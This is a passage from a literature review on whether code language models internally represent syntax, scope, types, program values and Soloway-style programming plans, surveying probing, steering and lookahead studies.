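When a probe predicted the syntax trees of Python code from models' internal representations, the best of four code models had an F1 score of 0.75. F1 combines the share of predicted branches that are right with the share of true branches that the probe finds. A version of one model with random weights in its layers scored 0.37. The probe worked best on the middle layers and needed only 64 to 128 of the 768 dimensions. But RoBERTa, which was trained only on English text, scored 0.68, slightly above the weakest code model. Apparently a probe can recover much of a syntax tree from any model that is good at combining nearby words and punctuation.

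Few researchers now dispute that code models represent the syntax tree, and *CoHalLo* (2025) uses *AST-Probe*'s encoding of it to locate hallucinated code. More recently, researchers have studied which models keep this information and how they use it. *Towards Understanding What State Space Models Learn About Code* (Wu, Verma and colleagues, 2026) compares two models of similar size trained on the same amount of data. RoCoder is a transformer, the usual architecture, in which tokens gather information from one another through attention. CodeSSM is a state space model, which mixes tokens with learned filters that run along the sequence. Wu and colleagues did not train a classifier as their probe, because it could have learned the task itself. Instead, they grouped hidden states into clusters with one label each and gave every new example the label of its nearest cluster.

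After its initial training, CodeSSM represented syntax better than RoCoder. In its deeper layers, it also better represented data flow, the links between where a program computes a value and where it uses it. It retained this information in programs of up to 8,000 tokens, about 32 times the length of the training texts. But when Wu and colleagues trained both models further to infer variables' types, CodeSSM lost syntactic information about nearby tokens, even though type inference needs it, while RoCoder gained it. CodeSSM is also the weaker model on this task. Wu and colleagues linked the loss to a change in the filters of the early layers, and a redesign that countered the change improved type inference by up to 2 F1 points.

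A model can also represent syntax correctly and still use it wrongly. Miller, Rai and Yao (2025), in *Mechanistic Understanding of Language Models in Syntactic Code Completion*, studied how CodeLlama-7b closes parentheses in lines such as `print(str(str(12`. The model writes the closing parentheses as a single token, so it must choose the right number in one step. It chose correctly for 88% of 168 prompts, and every prompt it failed had nine to eleven open parentheses. The logit lens showed that the right token typically first ranked highest at layer 25 of 32 when the line needed two closing parentheses, but only in the final layers when it needed three or four.

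Two attention heads, components that carry information from one token to another, contributed most when the line needed two parentheses. Both attended mainly to the innermost function call that was still open. One then promoted the right number of parentheses in each case, while the other always promoted two, which helped with some prompts and hurt with the rest. Miller and colleagues inferred this from attention patterns and the logit lens, but did not disable the heads to confirm it. If they are right, a probe on the second head might accurately identify the open calls without revealing that the head can promote the wrong number of parentheses.

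### Variables and scope

For the loop to work as a running total, the model also has to track which variable each `total` refers to. Troshin and Chirkova (2022) tested this in *Probing Pretrained Models of Source Codes* with an early probe for scope, the region of a program in which a variable exists. They inserted a line that prints a variable into Java functions and trained a linear probe to predict whether the variable exists at that point. In Java, a variable declared inside the braces of an `if` no longer exists after the closing brace, so the probe can't succeed just by detecting that the name has appeared before. All the models they tested beat the baseline of always answering yes.

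Another of their tasks tests something close to Soloway's variable plans. They replaced every occurrence of a variable's name with the placeholder `var` and had the probe choose the original from the 15 most common names. The probe had to rely on how the program uses the variable, and it did better than a classifier that counted the words in the function. However, programmers choose names such as `i` partly out of habit, so a correct guess is only indirect evidence that the model represents a variable's role.

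The models did much worse at telling correct programs from incorrect ones. Troshin and Chirkova collected 934 solutions to one competition problem, of which 550 were correct, and the probes barely beat the word counts. They concluded that models pretrained on code lack a deeper semantic understanding of it. That conclusion now looks dated as a general claim, since their largest model had 400 million parameters, and 934 programs is a small sample. Their positive results may also make the models look better than they were. *INSPECT* (2023) ran 15 probing tasks and found that most code models beat BERT, a model trained on ordinary text, on only seven.

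In one of their side experiments, which is relevant to beacons, renaming variables had little effect on the probes, except in the task of guessing names, whereas hiding punctuation made almost all of them perform worse. So the probes for structure and scope probably didn't rely on informative names, but they may have relied on other surface cues, such as braces and semicolons.

### Types and missing values

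A variable's type limits which plans can use it, since a running total needs a number and a flag needs a true-or-false value. In *Beyond Syntax*, North, Atapour-Abarghouei and Bencomo (2025) searched Llama 2 7B, GPT-J 6B and Pythia 2.8B for attention heads that, at a variable's name, attend most to the word that declares its type. They kept only the heads that did so in every Python, Java and Go example, and found such heads in all three models.

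North and colleagues then trained probes, each a small neural network, to predict a variable's type from the residual stream at its name. A probe trained on one language was 72% to 100% accurate on the other two. Disabling the heads lowered the Python probes' accuracy on Python from 100% to between 30% and 55%. The Java probes still scored 85% to 98% on Java, which suggests those models also carry type information specific to Java.

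North and colleagues interpret the transfer between languages as evidence of a representation of types that does not depend on syntax. A simpler explanation is that the probe may be detecting a copied word, since the heads attend to the type word itself and words such as `int` are the same in all three languages. The study has no control task that would distinguish between these explanations. Its abstract also mentions function scope, but the experiments cover only types, and the paper lists scope as future work.

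Gorgone and Carcassi (2026) generated 90,000 small programs for *TypeProbe* in three versions: Java, Python with type annotations and Python without them. Each program defines two functions that accept different types, then calls one of them with part of the function's name missing. One function might add 1 to a number and the other measure the length of a list, so the argument's type determines which one fits. Linear probes at the gap predicted the argument's type, the type of the call's result and the right function. Variable names were random in the standard programs and misleading in another set, where an integer might be named `var_str`.

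The scores below are for probes trained and tested on Python without annotations. Each score is the number of percentage points by which the probe beat a control probe with random labels.

| What the probe predicts | CodeLlama-7B | SantaCoder-1.1B | Perfect score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argument's type | 84 | 85 | about 88 |
| Argument's type, misleading names | 61 | 76 | about 88 |
| Result's type | 44 | 40 | about 88 |
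| Result's type, misleading names | 32 | 32 | about 88 |
| Which function fits | 12 | 4 | 50 |

Probes could easily read the argument's type, and those trained on this untyped Python partly transferred to Java, scoring 47 for CodeLlama and 73 for SantaCoder. But that type is often clear from the line that creates the variable, as in `n = 30328`. Choosing the right function is harder, because without annotations the model has to infer from a function's body what type it accepts. Probes for the accepted type found almost nothing in untyped Python, although they scored 43 or more in Java and annotated Python, where the types are written in the program. Recognising a running total requires this harder kind of inference, since nothing in the program declares that a variable is a total.

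The random-label control adds little, because Gorgone and Carcassi drew a new label for every token, which leaves a probe nothing to memorise. The misleading names are a better check, and they lowered scores without reducing them to chance. The study didn't test whether the models use the type information. (Steering experiments on type prediction do, and belong with the evidence on conventions.)

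Programs must also handle values that may be missing, such as Python's `None`, which call for a test much like Soloway's skip guard. dmodel, a group that applies interpretability methods to program analysis, wrote 15 short programs that use such values and had models of various sizes, at various points in training, complete them. The models handled the values correctly within a small region of code before they could follow them from one part of the program to another. Using a probe, dmodel also found that an internal representation of whether a value may be missing develops as models get larger and train for longer. The order of development is relevant to plans because merging scatters a plan's lines across a program, and a model that can represent a fact only near the line that establishes it would lose track of the plan.

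### Changing values

A program's syntax, scope and types stay fixed while it runs, but the value of a running total changes. Jin and Rinard (2024) ran the most careful experiment on whether models track changing values, in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*. They used Karel, a teaching language in which a program steers a robot around a grid. Their version had no loops or branches, only five commands: move forward, turn left, turn right, put down a marker and pick up a marker.

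Jin and Rinard trained a model with 350 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 random programs of six to ten commands. Each program followed five pairs of grids, which showed the robot's world before and after the program ran. The text never showed the grid partway through. At the end of training, they gave the model new pairs of grids, and it wrote a correct program for 92.4% of them.

As the model wrote each command, they ran the unfinished program and recorded the robot's position relative to its start, the direction it faced and whether an obstacle blocked it. They then trained probes to predict these three facts from the model's hidden state, averaged over its layers. They scored each probe by the geometric mean of its three accuracies. At the end of training, a linear probe scored 63.2%, and a neural network with two hidden layers scored 82.3%.

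The probes' scores followed the model's progress. For the first half of training, the model mostly wrote repetitive programs, and about 10% were correct. Its programs then became more varied, and the probes' scores fell to their lowest point. In the last quarter, the share of correct programs rose from 25% to over 90%, and the probes' scores also rose. Over the second half of training, the probes' scores correlated with the share of correct programs, with $R^2$ between 0.82 and 0.90, where 1 is a perfect linear fit. This correlation alone is weak evidence, because any two quantities that rise during training will correlate.

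A more serious problem is that the probe might compute the robot's position itself. If the hidden states contained only the starting grid and a list of the commands so far, a neural network probe could learn to follow the commands. Jin and Rinard tested this by changing what the commands mean. Suppose the robot faces north and the program is "turn right, move". Normally it ends one square to the east, facing east. In the "flip" version, left and right are swapped, so it ends one square to the west, facing west. In the "adversarial" version, all five commands change meaning. "Turn right" moves the robot forward and "move" turns it left, so it ends one square to the north, facing west.

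The model's hidden states stay exactly as they were. Jin and Rinard recomputed the robot's positions under the new meanings and trained new probes to predict them. A probe that works from a list of commands should learn any set of meanings about equally well. If the hidden states already contain the robot's true position, it should do better with the true meanings. It did:

| Probe | True meanings | Flip | Adversarial |
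|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2 | 57.3 | 53.1 |
| One hidden layer | 79.1 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
| Two hidden layers | 82.3 | 80.6 | 76.1 |

Early in training, when the model wrote only a few different programs, the probes learned the true and flipped meanings equally well, as expected if the model did not yet represent the robot's position.

Jin and Rinard conclude that the probes can't account for the whole result, and the table supports them. It also suggests that the probes account for much of it, since the strongest one still reached 76.1% with meanings the model had never encountered. The model's exact contribution is hard to determine. The flip version probably underestimates it, because a probe can get most of the flipped positions by mirroring the true ones. The adversarial version may overestimate it, because the two marker commands turn the robot instead of leaving it where it is as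 they normally do, which may make the new positions harder to predict.

The experiment also gave an early sign of lookahead. Probes could predict what the robot's state would be after the next one or two commands, before the model had written them. For two commands ahead, the strongest probe scored 77.3%, compared with 75.6% for a baseline that predicted no change. The margin is small, but the baseline had the advantage of using the robot's exact current state, which the probe could only estimate.

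The same thing is harder to show in ordinary code. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) ran real Python solutions to standard programming exercises, recorded the final value of a variable and trained probes to read that value from four code models. The probes easily beat guessing from all possible values, but did no better than guessing among the values already in the prompt, which would be right about 31% of the time. A probe for a running total could fail in the same way, by picking up a number that appears in the program instead of the sum.

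### Readable and usable answers

A probe may find the right value before the rest of the model can use it. *From Brewing into Resolution* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured this gap in 16 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, using 24,300 short Python programs whose answer is a single digit. Each program ends with an unfinished comment such as `# The value of result is "`, and the model has to supply the digit.

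Chen and colleagues tested the last token's hidden state at each layer in two ways. A linear probe showed whether the answer could be read from the state. To test whether the model could use it, they copied the state into the same layer of a second run, where the prompt contained the unfinished comment but not the program. The remaining layers then had to produce the digit from the copied state alone. Because the comment by itself strongly biases the model toward 1, they subtracted the score each digit gets without a copied state.

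The probe was usually right first. In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, which has 28 layers, the probe was first right an average of 10.7 layers before the first layer where both tests were right. Across models, the gap was 24% to 42% of the depth. Part of this gap follows from the definitions, because both tests can't be right before the probe is. A lucky guess by the probe in an early layer would also widen the gap, but the main findings held when Chen and colleagues required two or three correct layers in a row. The most informative result is that the probe was right no later than the copied state in 74.2% of cases, which the definitions do not guarantee.

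What happened next depended on the kind of program. The table gives percentages for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and excludes the few programs whose answer the probe never found.

| Program | Usable, final answer right | Usable, final answer wrong | Never usable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing a value along | 70.8 | 13.8 | 15.3 |
| Choosing a branch | 59.2 | 22.7 | 18.1 |
| Arithmetic | 26.2 | 35.6 | 38.2 |
| Nested function calls | 27.7 | 28.9 | 43.4 |
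| Loop | 35.5 | 31.1 | 33.3 |
| The same loop, written out | 28.0 | 26.7 | 45.3 |

In the arithmetic programs, the model often reached a usable answer and then lost it in later layers. Copying the earlier state into a later layer corrected an average of 47.8% of such errors across all the tasks. The model still correctly answered 17.7% of the cases that never passed both tests, compared with 10% expected from guessing, so the label "never usable" is slightly exaggerated.

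The last two rows compare programs that do identical work. For example, this loop updates two variables four times and leaves 5 in `a`:

```python
a, b = 3, 4
for i in range(4):
    a, b = b, a + 1
```

The written-out version repeats the update line four times. The answer became readable at about the same depth in both forms, but it became usable more often in the loop. For programs with two variables, Chen and colleagues found a likely source of the difference in layers 25 and 26, in the feed-forward parts, which process each token separately. Copying the output of these parts from the loop's run into the written-out program's run closed 82.6% of the gap in how strongly the model favoured the right digit, but corrected only 13 of 70 wrong answers. Copying the output from an unrelated program closed 29.5% and corrected none.

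A probe on the middle layers would have found the answer in both programs, wrongly suggesting that the model handled them equally well. Similarly, when testing for parts of a plan, a probe might detect two versions of a running total equally well even if the model could use only one of them.

### From parts to plans

The evidence that models represent these parts is strongest for syntax and for types that a program states or makes obvious. Plans depend mostly on facts that a model has to infer from how code behaves, and the evidence for those is weaker, as the search for the right function in untyped Python shows.

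A model could represent every part perfectly and still not represent plans. For example, in a program where `i` starts at 0, the line `i = i + 1` can serve different purposes. The variable is a counter if the program later divides a total by `i`, but it marks a position if the program uses `i` to pick out items from a list. The line's syntax and the variable's scope, type and values (0, 1, 2 and so on) can be the same in both programs, but Soloway's variable plans are distinguished by purpose. Of the parts considered here, data flow comes nearest to capturing purpose, because it links the variable to the lines that use it. Lines with different syntax trees can also carry out the same plan, as `total += num` and `total = total + num` do.

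Tracking values and recognising plans are separate skills, though the experts Détienne and Soloway studied did both. Jin and Rinard's model does something closer to tracking values. Its programs were random sequences of commands for a robot, so it had no stock solutions to learn, but its hidden states still came to reflect the robot's position. A model could therefore follow a program step by step without grouping any of the steps into a plan.

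## Do models represent a plan as one unit?

Recognising a plan means treating several lines of code as one unit with one purpose. If a code model does this, part of its hidden states should stay much the same when a running-total loop gets new variable names or is translated from Python to Java, and should change when the loop does a different job. Researchers have run tests like this on whole programs and short functions, but apparently never on the plans that Soloway and Ehrlich described.

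### Same job, different names or language

In *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs*, Yin, Gu and Shen (2025) looked for layers that represent what a program does, regardless of how it is written. They studied Llama-3.1-8B, a general-purpose model, and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a model specialized for code, using a benchmark with solutions to the same problems in several languages. At each layer, they averaged the hidden states of all the tokens in each program into one vector. They compared these vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

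In the first test, Yin and colleagues replaced the names of a function's variables with short random strings and compared the result with the original. In the second, they compared solutions to one problem in two languages. Similarity was at or near its highest in the middle of each model, in layers 8 to 15 of 32 in Llama and layers 31 to 43 of 64 in Qwen. They also trained a linear probe to predict which type of syntax-tree node each token belongs to, and the probe did worst in the same stretches, at layers 9 and 36. They call these stretches "concept layers" and conclude that the models turn code into a universal representation of its logic there.

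The two similarity tests are weak evidence that models represent a plan as one unit. A renamed function keeps all its keywords, operators and punctuation, so its average vector could hardly change completely. Translations of a function may well share names, and Yin and colleagues did not test programs that were both renamed and translated. They also don't report how similar two unrelated programs are, so readers can't tell whether a high score is unusual.

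*Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (Diera, Galke Poech and Tichy, 2026) measured that background in three other code models. Random pairs of programs had an average similarity of at least 0.74 at every layer, and at least 0.94 in one model. The similarity is high because all the vectors share a large component. Suppose the first number in every program's vector is 10, and only the second depends on what the program does. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a similarity of 0.98, although their informative parts are opposites. Subtracting the average vector, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), and the similarity drops to −1.

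The shared component probably doesn't explain why similarity peaks in the middle layers. In CodeLlama, one of the models Diera and colleagues tested, representations of unrelated programs were least similar around the middle layers. If the same is true of Llama-3.1-8B, its peak is above the background similarity between unrelated programs, though nobody knows by how much.

A simpler explanation for the dip in the syntax probe's accuracy may be that the probe relies on token identity, which becomes harder to decode after the earliest layers. A token such as `for` nearly determines its own node type, so the probe can succeed by identifying the token. *AST-Probe*, which had to reconstruct the whole syntax tree, worked best on middle layers.

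A further experiment by Yin and colleagues is more convincing, because it includes programs that do different things. They used the similarity between two programs to decide whether both had the same function, with a threshold set on separate examples. Llama's best F1 score was 0.823, at layer 9, compared with 0.684 when they asked the model directly. Qwen reached about 0.86 at layer 38, compared with 0.768. (If half the pairs matched, answering yes every time would score 0.667.) The middle layers therefore carry information about what a program is for, or at least which problem it solves.

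Kargaran, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models*, built the comparison with unrelated programs into their measure. They took 581 code snippets, each available in seven languages, and computed the similarity $c_{ij}$ between snippet $i$ in one language and snippet $j$ in another. The alignment score is the share of snippets for which the true match beats every mismatch:

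$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{I}\left(c_{ii} > \max_{j\neq i}\{c_{ij},\, c_{ji}\}\right)$$

Here $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A component common to all programs can't raise this score, which still averaged about 0.9 shortly before the final layer. But the snippets come from a tutorial site whose translations keep the same variable names and usually the same comments, so a model could match them by vocabulary alone. The scores also cast doubt on where the concept layers are, because in Llama-3.1-8B, which both teams studied, alignment kept rising well past layer 15.

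Kargaran and colleagues also applied the logit lens to models translating code. In one example, CodeLlama was translating a Java `for` loop into Rust, which writes a range of numbers with two dots. At that position, the logit lens showed "until" and "through", which have a similar meaning but aren't keywords in either language. This looks like a representation of a range that doesn't depend on the language. But a range is only one part of a loop, and the example doesn't show that the model used this representation to produce the dots.

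The cross-language comparison with the best controls is in an appendix by Diera and colleagues, who used it to choose a layer for other experiments. Their programs were competition entries in 11 languages, not translations of one another, which makes shared names less likely. They subtracted the average vector and kept only programs of 200 to 800 characters, because length affects similarity and the average Rust solution was six times as long as the average Python one. With these controls, the vectors for two solutions to the same problem were still more alike than those for solutions to different problems, especially in the middle and later layers.

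They also trained linear probes to predict the tags attached to each problem. In CodeLlama and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, this worked best slightly more than halfway through the model. Tags on competition sites often name a technique close to a plan, such as binary search, but they can also name a topic, such as geometry. Because tags describe the problem rather than a particular solution, a probe might detect what the problem is about without detecting how the program solves it. A second probe could identify the programming language almost perfectly at nearly every layer. The layers that best represent a program's purpose therefore also represent its language, so "language-agnostic" is too strong a description of them.

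Diera and colleagues also tested how strong the shared information is. They mapped solutions in two languages into the vector space of a third, then used each solution in one language to rank 100 solutions in the other. The aim was to rank the solution to the same problem first. The score, which is the average of 1 divided by the correct solution's rank, was between 0.19 and 0.22, depending on the third language. Random ranking would score about 0.05. The method may have lost some information, since they had only 107 paired examples to learn the maps from. Still, the scores are low for a representation that supposedly captures a program's logic in any language.

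These studies show that the problem a whole program solves can be read from hidden states, but they don't show this for a plan, so they meet the first of the four conditions only for whole programs. They only partly meet the second, that the reading still works when names, wording and languages change. Averaging hidden states over a whole program also can't show which lines belong together. For example, a program in Soloway's experiments that computes an average merges a counter with a running total, and the average of its hidden states mixes the two.

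Yin and colleagues did intervene on their models, but to find neurons for particular programming languages. Disabling 315 neurons in Llama reduced its success rate on Go problems from 34.8% to 4.3%, but on Python problems only from 46.3% to 44.5%. They also found about 12,000 neurons that matter for all five languages. Disabling these left the model unable to solve any problem, though disabling the same number of random neurons also more than halved its successes in every language. These results don't meet the third condition, that changing the representation should make the model write code that follows a different plan.

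### Features for what a function does

The evidence is better for a single direction that tracks what code does, though it comes from an old model, Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in March 2024. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the model's middle layer. They chose code for some of their most detailed tests because one can say exactly what a piece of code does.

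One feature was active on the names of functions that add numbers. It was active on the name `bar` when that function added its two inputs, but not when it multiplied them. A harder test used a program that defined `foo` to add and `goo` to multiply, then defined `bar` to call one of them. The feature was active on `bar` when it called `foo` but not when it called `goo`. Both versions contain the same plus and multiplication signs, so the model couldn't tell them apart by counting symbols. It had to use the fact that `foo` adds when it processed the definition of `bar`.

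Templeton and colleagues then steered the model with this feature. They asked for the output of a program that multiplies 1 by 2, and the model correctly answered 2. When they held the feature at five times its highest normal value, the model answered 3 and said that the function returns the sum of its inputs. The feature was also among the ten that contributed most when the model worked out the result of code containing an addition function.

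The evidence for the addition feature goes further than the similarity studies, because the feature is readable, doesn't depend on the function's name, and affects the output. But the steering changed how the model read existing code, and the third condition concerns the code it writes. The published examples of the feature are all in Python. None of them tests the fourth condition, slots, for instance by changing which variables the function adds.

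Addition is also an operation, not a plan. A feature for addition might activate on both a counter and a running total, or it might not activate on a loop that adds up a list. A test with loops would show whether the feature covers stock solutions or only the arithmetic inside them, but Templeton and colleagues don't report one.

A second feature responded to errors in code. It was active on a variable misspelled as `rihgt` in Python, C and Scheme, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. It was also active on division by zero, on text passed to a function that needs a number, and on several other errors. Setting the feature to three times its normal maximum made the model report an error in a program that had none. Setting it to a strongly negative value made the model ignore a real error and give the output that the corrected program would have produced.

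In one variation, the researchers added Python's prompt for a new line of code, and the model wrote the function again with the spelling corrected. So a feature of this kind can change the code a model writes, although the researchers warn that the result was sensitive to the details of the prompt. But the feature concerns whether code is faulty rather than what the code is for, and correcting a spelling doesn't change the plan.

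Both features came from a search through millions of candidates for good examples, and their names may overstate what they represent. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a forum post, objects to naming a feature after the text that activates it most strongly. The study's best-known feature is named after the Golden Gate Bridge, but according to the post, most of the text that activates it has nothing to do with the bridge. Templeton and colleagues found that features became less specific at weaker activations, and said sensitivity was harder to measure. Measuring the addition feature's sensitivity would mean testing it on hundreds of functions that add in different ways.

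A later paper, *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), extends the method to Google's Gemma models. It uses ready-made autoencoders, with eight times as many features as the hidden state has numbers, to isolate directions for code correctness. The same direction could mark both a correct sort and a correct running total, so it wouldn't distinguish one plan from another.

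### Roles of variables

Soloway's frames for the counter and the running total each describe the job of a single variable. Later researchers turned this idea into a list of variable roles. *A Study of Variable-Role-based Feature Enrichment in Neural Models of Code* (2023) takes two roles from Sajaniemi's categories. A stepper is a numeric loop variable that moves through a series of values by arithmetic, such as `i` in a loop that counts to five. A walker goes through a collection item by item. The study added these roles to programs as extra information for neural models.

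*Do LMs Know What Variables Do?* (2026) brings roles to the interpretation of code models' representations, and comes closest to Soloway's variable plans. It defines each role by rules that a computer can apply, so that nobody has to label thousands of variables by hand. The running total corresponds to a role called the gatherer. A gatherer must be numeric, must not be a stepper or a walker, and must update itself inside a loop using data that varies. Applied to three update lines, the rule works like this:

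| Update line in the loop | Gatherer? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `total = total + num` | yes | adds a varying input to its own earlier value |
| `count = count + 1` | no | adds a fixed amount |
| `total = num + num` | no | doesn't use its own earlier value |

The rule does not use the variable's name. A variable in another role, the most wanted holder, stores the best value found so far. The rules for this role also cover a second variable that changes at the same time, as when a program stores the highest score in `best` and the position of that score in `winner`. Labeling `winner` correctly requires recognizing that it depends on the comparison that controls `best`.

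Roles still capture less than plans in two ways. The rules for assigning roles depend on how a program computes a value, not on what the value is for, so a counter and a list position can both be steppers. A role also belongs to only one variable, whereas the averaging plan needs a total, a counter, a loop, a stop value and a guarded division to work together. A model could therefore represent every variable's role without representing the combination.

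No published study appears to have probed a code model for Soloway and Ehrlich's plans by name. Chen and colleagues reviewed earlier probing of code models and listed work on syntax, information about identifiers and whether two programs are equivalent. Nobody seems to have studied features for design patterns, the larger standard structures that software engineers use to organise programs. Research on whether a model chooses its approach in advance does include sorting algorithms. Research on idioms concerns methods for finding recurring fragments in large collections of code, not inside a model.

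### Naming a plan when asked

Nobody has looked for these plans in hidden states, but education researchers have asked models to name them. In *Generating Planning Feedback for Open-Ended Programming Exercises with LLMs*, Demirtaş, Zheng and colleagues (2025) wanted to give students feedback on their intended plan, even when their program didn't work. They collected 1,616 student solutions to 116 short Python exercises and labelled each solution using a list of nine plans, including counting items, totalling a collection, finding the best item and searching for the first match. A solution could contain several of these plans or none.

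They gave GPT-4o, a model from 2024, a description of each plan and three examples, and compared its labels with their own. They also fine-tuned the smaller GPT-4o-mini on the instructors' solutions. For comparison, they wrote rules that looked for typical patterns in the syntax tree, and built a classifier on CodeBERT, an older model that turns a program into a vector. This classifier gave each student program the labels of the instructors' solutions with the most similar vectors. The table shows F1 scores:

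| Method | All programs | Passed every test | Passed every test, names replaced | Syntax errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax-tree rules | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.18 |
| CodeBERT vectors | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.69 |

Replacing names such as `counter` with meaningless ones made no significant difference to the GPT models, so they didn't depend on the most obvious beacons. They could also often identify the intended plan in programs that wouldn't run. They were much worse at recognising that a program contained none of the nine plans, and tended to name one anyway. Human experts show a similar bias when they fill in the line they expect, but the models' bias may come partly from their training. The instructors' solutions always contained at least one plan, and the fine-tuned models were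 especially poor at answering "none".

The fine-tuned models may have succeeded partly by recognising each exercise and repeating the instructor's labels. They had trained on the instructor's solution to every exercise, and 68.6% of the student programs contained exactly the same plans as the instructor's, so this shortcut alone would label 68.6% of programs completely correctly. The fine-tuned GPT-4o got 70.2% completely right and the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini 71.6%. The prompted GPT-4o also got 71.6%, and its result is better evidence because it saw at most 27 examples.

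The CodeBERT comparison is the only one that works directly from a model's internal vectors, so it comes closest to a probe for plans. It suggests that the vectors partly group programs by plan and that they depend on names, since the score fell from 0.65 to 0.53 without them. However, the same shortcut could affect this result, because the instructor's solution most similar to a given program will often be for the same exercise. CodeBERT is also a small model from 2020, so its weakness is little evidence about newer models.

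### From naming to writing

When GPT-4o correctly names a plan, the label must be readable from its hidden states, because it computes its answer from them. In this narrow sense, the model meets the first condition, and its scores on programs with new names are partial evidence that it meets the second. But the prompt listed nine plans and asked which of them the program contained, so the model may have worked out the label only to answer the question. These results don't show what its hidden states contain when a user, without mentioning plans, asks for a program that averages some numbers.

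Naming a plan is also a different task from writing one. To name a plan, a model goes from finished code to a description, and it can draw on the many textbooks and tutorials that explain code in words. To write one, it goes from a goal to code, and it could do so by continuing familiar token sequences without forming the category that the label names. People can have one ability without the other, since Soloway and Ehrlich's experts used plans without being aware of them. A model might do the reverse and label plans fluently without using those labels when it writes code. One could test this by finding the activation direction that distinguishes "counting" from "totalling" while the model labels programs, adding it while the model writes a program, and checking whether the loop changes accordingly.

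Researchers can test how a model writes code without access to its hidden states by changing the code it has to continue. In *Do Large Code Models Understand Programming Concepts?*, Hooda, Christodorescu and colleagues (2024) tested ten models this way, including StarCoder, Llama 2, Code Llama and PaLM 2. They made semantics-preserving edits to correct Python solutions, cut off the original and edited versions at the same place, and had each model complete both. They then ran tests on the completed programs. The effect of an edit is the average change in a model's success, in either direction. The ranges below cover all ten models on two sets of problems.

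| Edit | Effect on success |
|---|---|
| Replace variable names with random strings | 12% to 29% |
| Shuffle the names among the variables | 15% to 29% |
| Reverse an `if` condition and swap its branches | 16% to 33% |
| Swap two independent statements | 5% to 13% |
| Rename a variable from its second assignment on | 5% to 34% |

Hooda and colleagues' conclusion that the models lack an understanding of data flow and control flow is too sweeping, even for the ten models they tested, all of which are several generations old. Those models often finished the edited programs correctly, and larger ones generally coped better with new names. The results do show that the models' success at writing depended partly on the form of the code, including names that don't affect what it does. GPT-4o's labels, by contrast, held up when names were removed. The two studies used different models and tasks, so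 they don't show a gap between labelling and writing code in any one model, but the contrast is a reason not to infer one ability from the other.

One of their examples suggests that a model might rely on the usual plan rather than the condition as written. The program finds the path with the largest sum through a triangle of numbers, so at each step it has to add the larger of two neighbours. The original condition tests whether the left neighbour is greater than the right, and StarCoder correctly continued with a line that adds the left one. When the condition was changed to test whether the left neighbour is less than or equal to the right, StarCoder wrote the same line, which now adds the smaller number. Soloway and Ehrlich's experts made the same kind of mistake on unplan-like programs.

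The model may have been continuing familiar strings from its training data. In StarCoder's data, `>` was 3.8 times as common as `<=`. Replacing `>` with `<=` lowered the model's success by 16.9%, but the opposite replacement lowered it by only 1.5%. The model would also do worse with the rarer operator if it had a plan for keeping the larger value and that plan had a typical form, as people's plans do. Probing the hidden states just after the edited condition could help to decide between these explanations. If the states correctly encoded which neighbour was larger, the model would have had the information it needed and written the usual line anyway.

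## Does a model choose its approach before writing the code?

A running-total loop usually opens with `total = 0`, and a search for the largest number in a list with something like `largest = numbers[0]`. Each opening suits only one of the two methods, so the model's hidden states may already contain information about the rest of the loop when it writes the first line. That would be lookahead. To choose an approach in advance, the model would need both lookahead and a programming plan, and it could have either one alone. For instance, its hidden state at the word `for` could already favour the colon at the end of the line, which is lookahead but doesn't require a plan. It could also have a plan without lookahead, if it recognised a running total only once most of the loop was written.

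The best-known evidence for lookahead comes from poetry. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the line became "His hunger was a powerful habit", so the words before the rhyme changed as well as the rhyme. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) points out that this evidence consists of a few persuasive examples from one closed model.

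### A test for lookahead in code

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, turned the rhyme experiment into a general test and applied it to code. They studied Gemma-2-2B, a Google model from 2024 with two billion parameters. Most of their work was on the version that had gone through instruction tuning, which is further training to make a model better at doing what users ask. They took features from sparse autoencoders and counted a feature as evidence of lookahead if it met two criteria:

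1. The feature favours a token that the model writes later. This target has to be among the feature's top tokens under the logit lens.
2. Suppressing the feature early changes the path and removes the target. When the researchers subtract the feature's direction from the hidden state and let the model continue, the next token has to change, at least one token between it and the target has to change, and the target has to disappear from the output.

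A case counted as improvisation if a feature met the first criterion but affected the target only just before the model wrote it. A case remained undecided if the target already appeared in the prompt, since the model might be copying it, or if the suppression turned the output into nonsense.

Testing every feature would take far too long. Gemma-2-2B has 26 layers with about 16,000 features each, so a text of 100 tokens has over 40 million combinations of layer, feature and token. (The paper gives 4.2 million, apparently in error.) Nainani and colleagues first ranked features by their estimated effect on the model's next token, and kept just enough to recover at least 60% of the original prediction when all the others were set to zero. This left 20,000 to 30,000 combinations. They then applied the logit lens and kept only the features that promoted a token the model later wrote. They grouped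 features with the same layer, token and target into clusters, usually of about 50, and suppressed each whole cluster at several strengths. When a cluster passed, they worked backwards through the text to find the earliest point at which suppression still removed the target.

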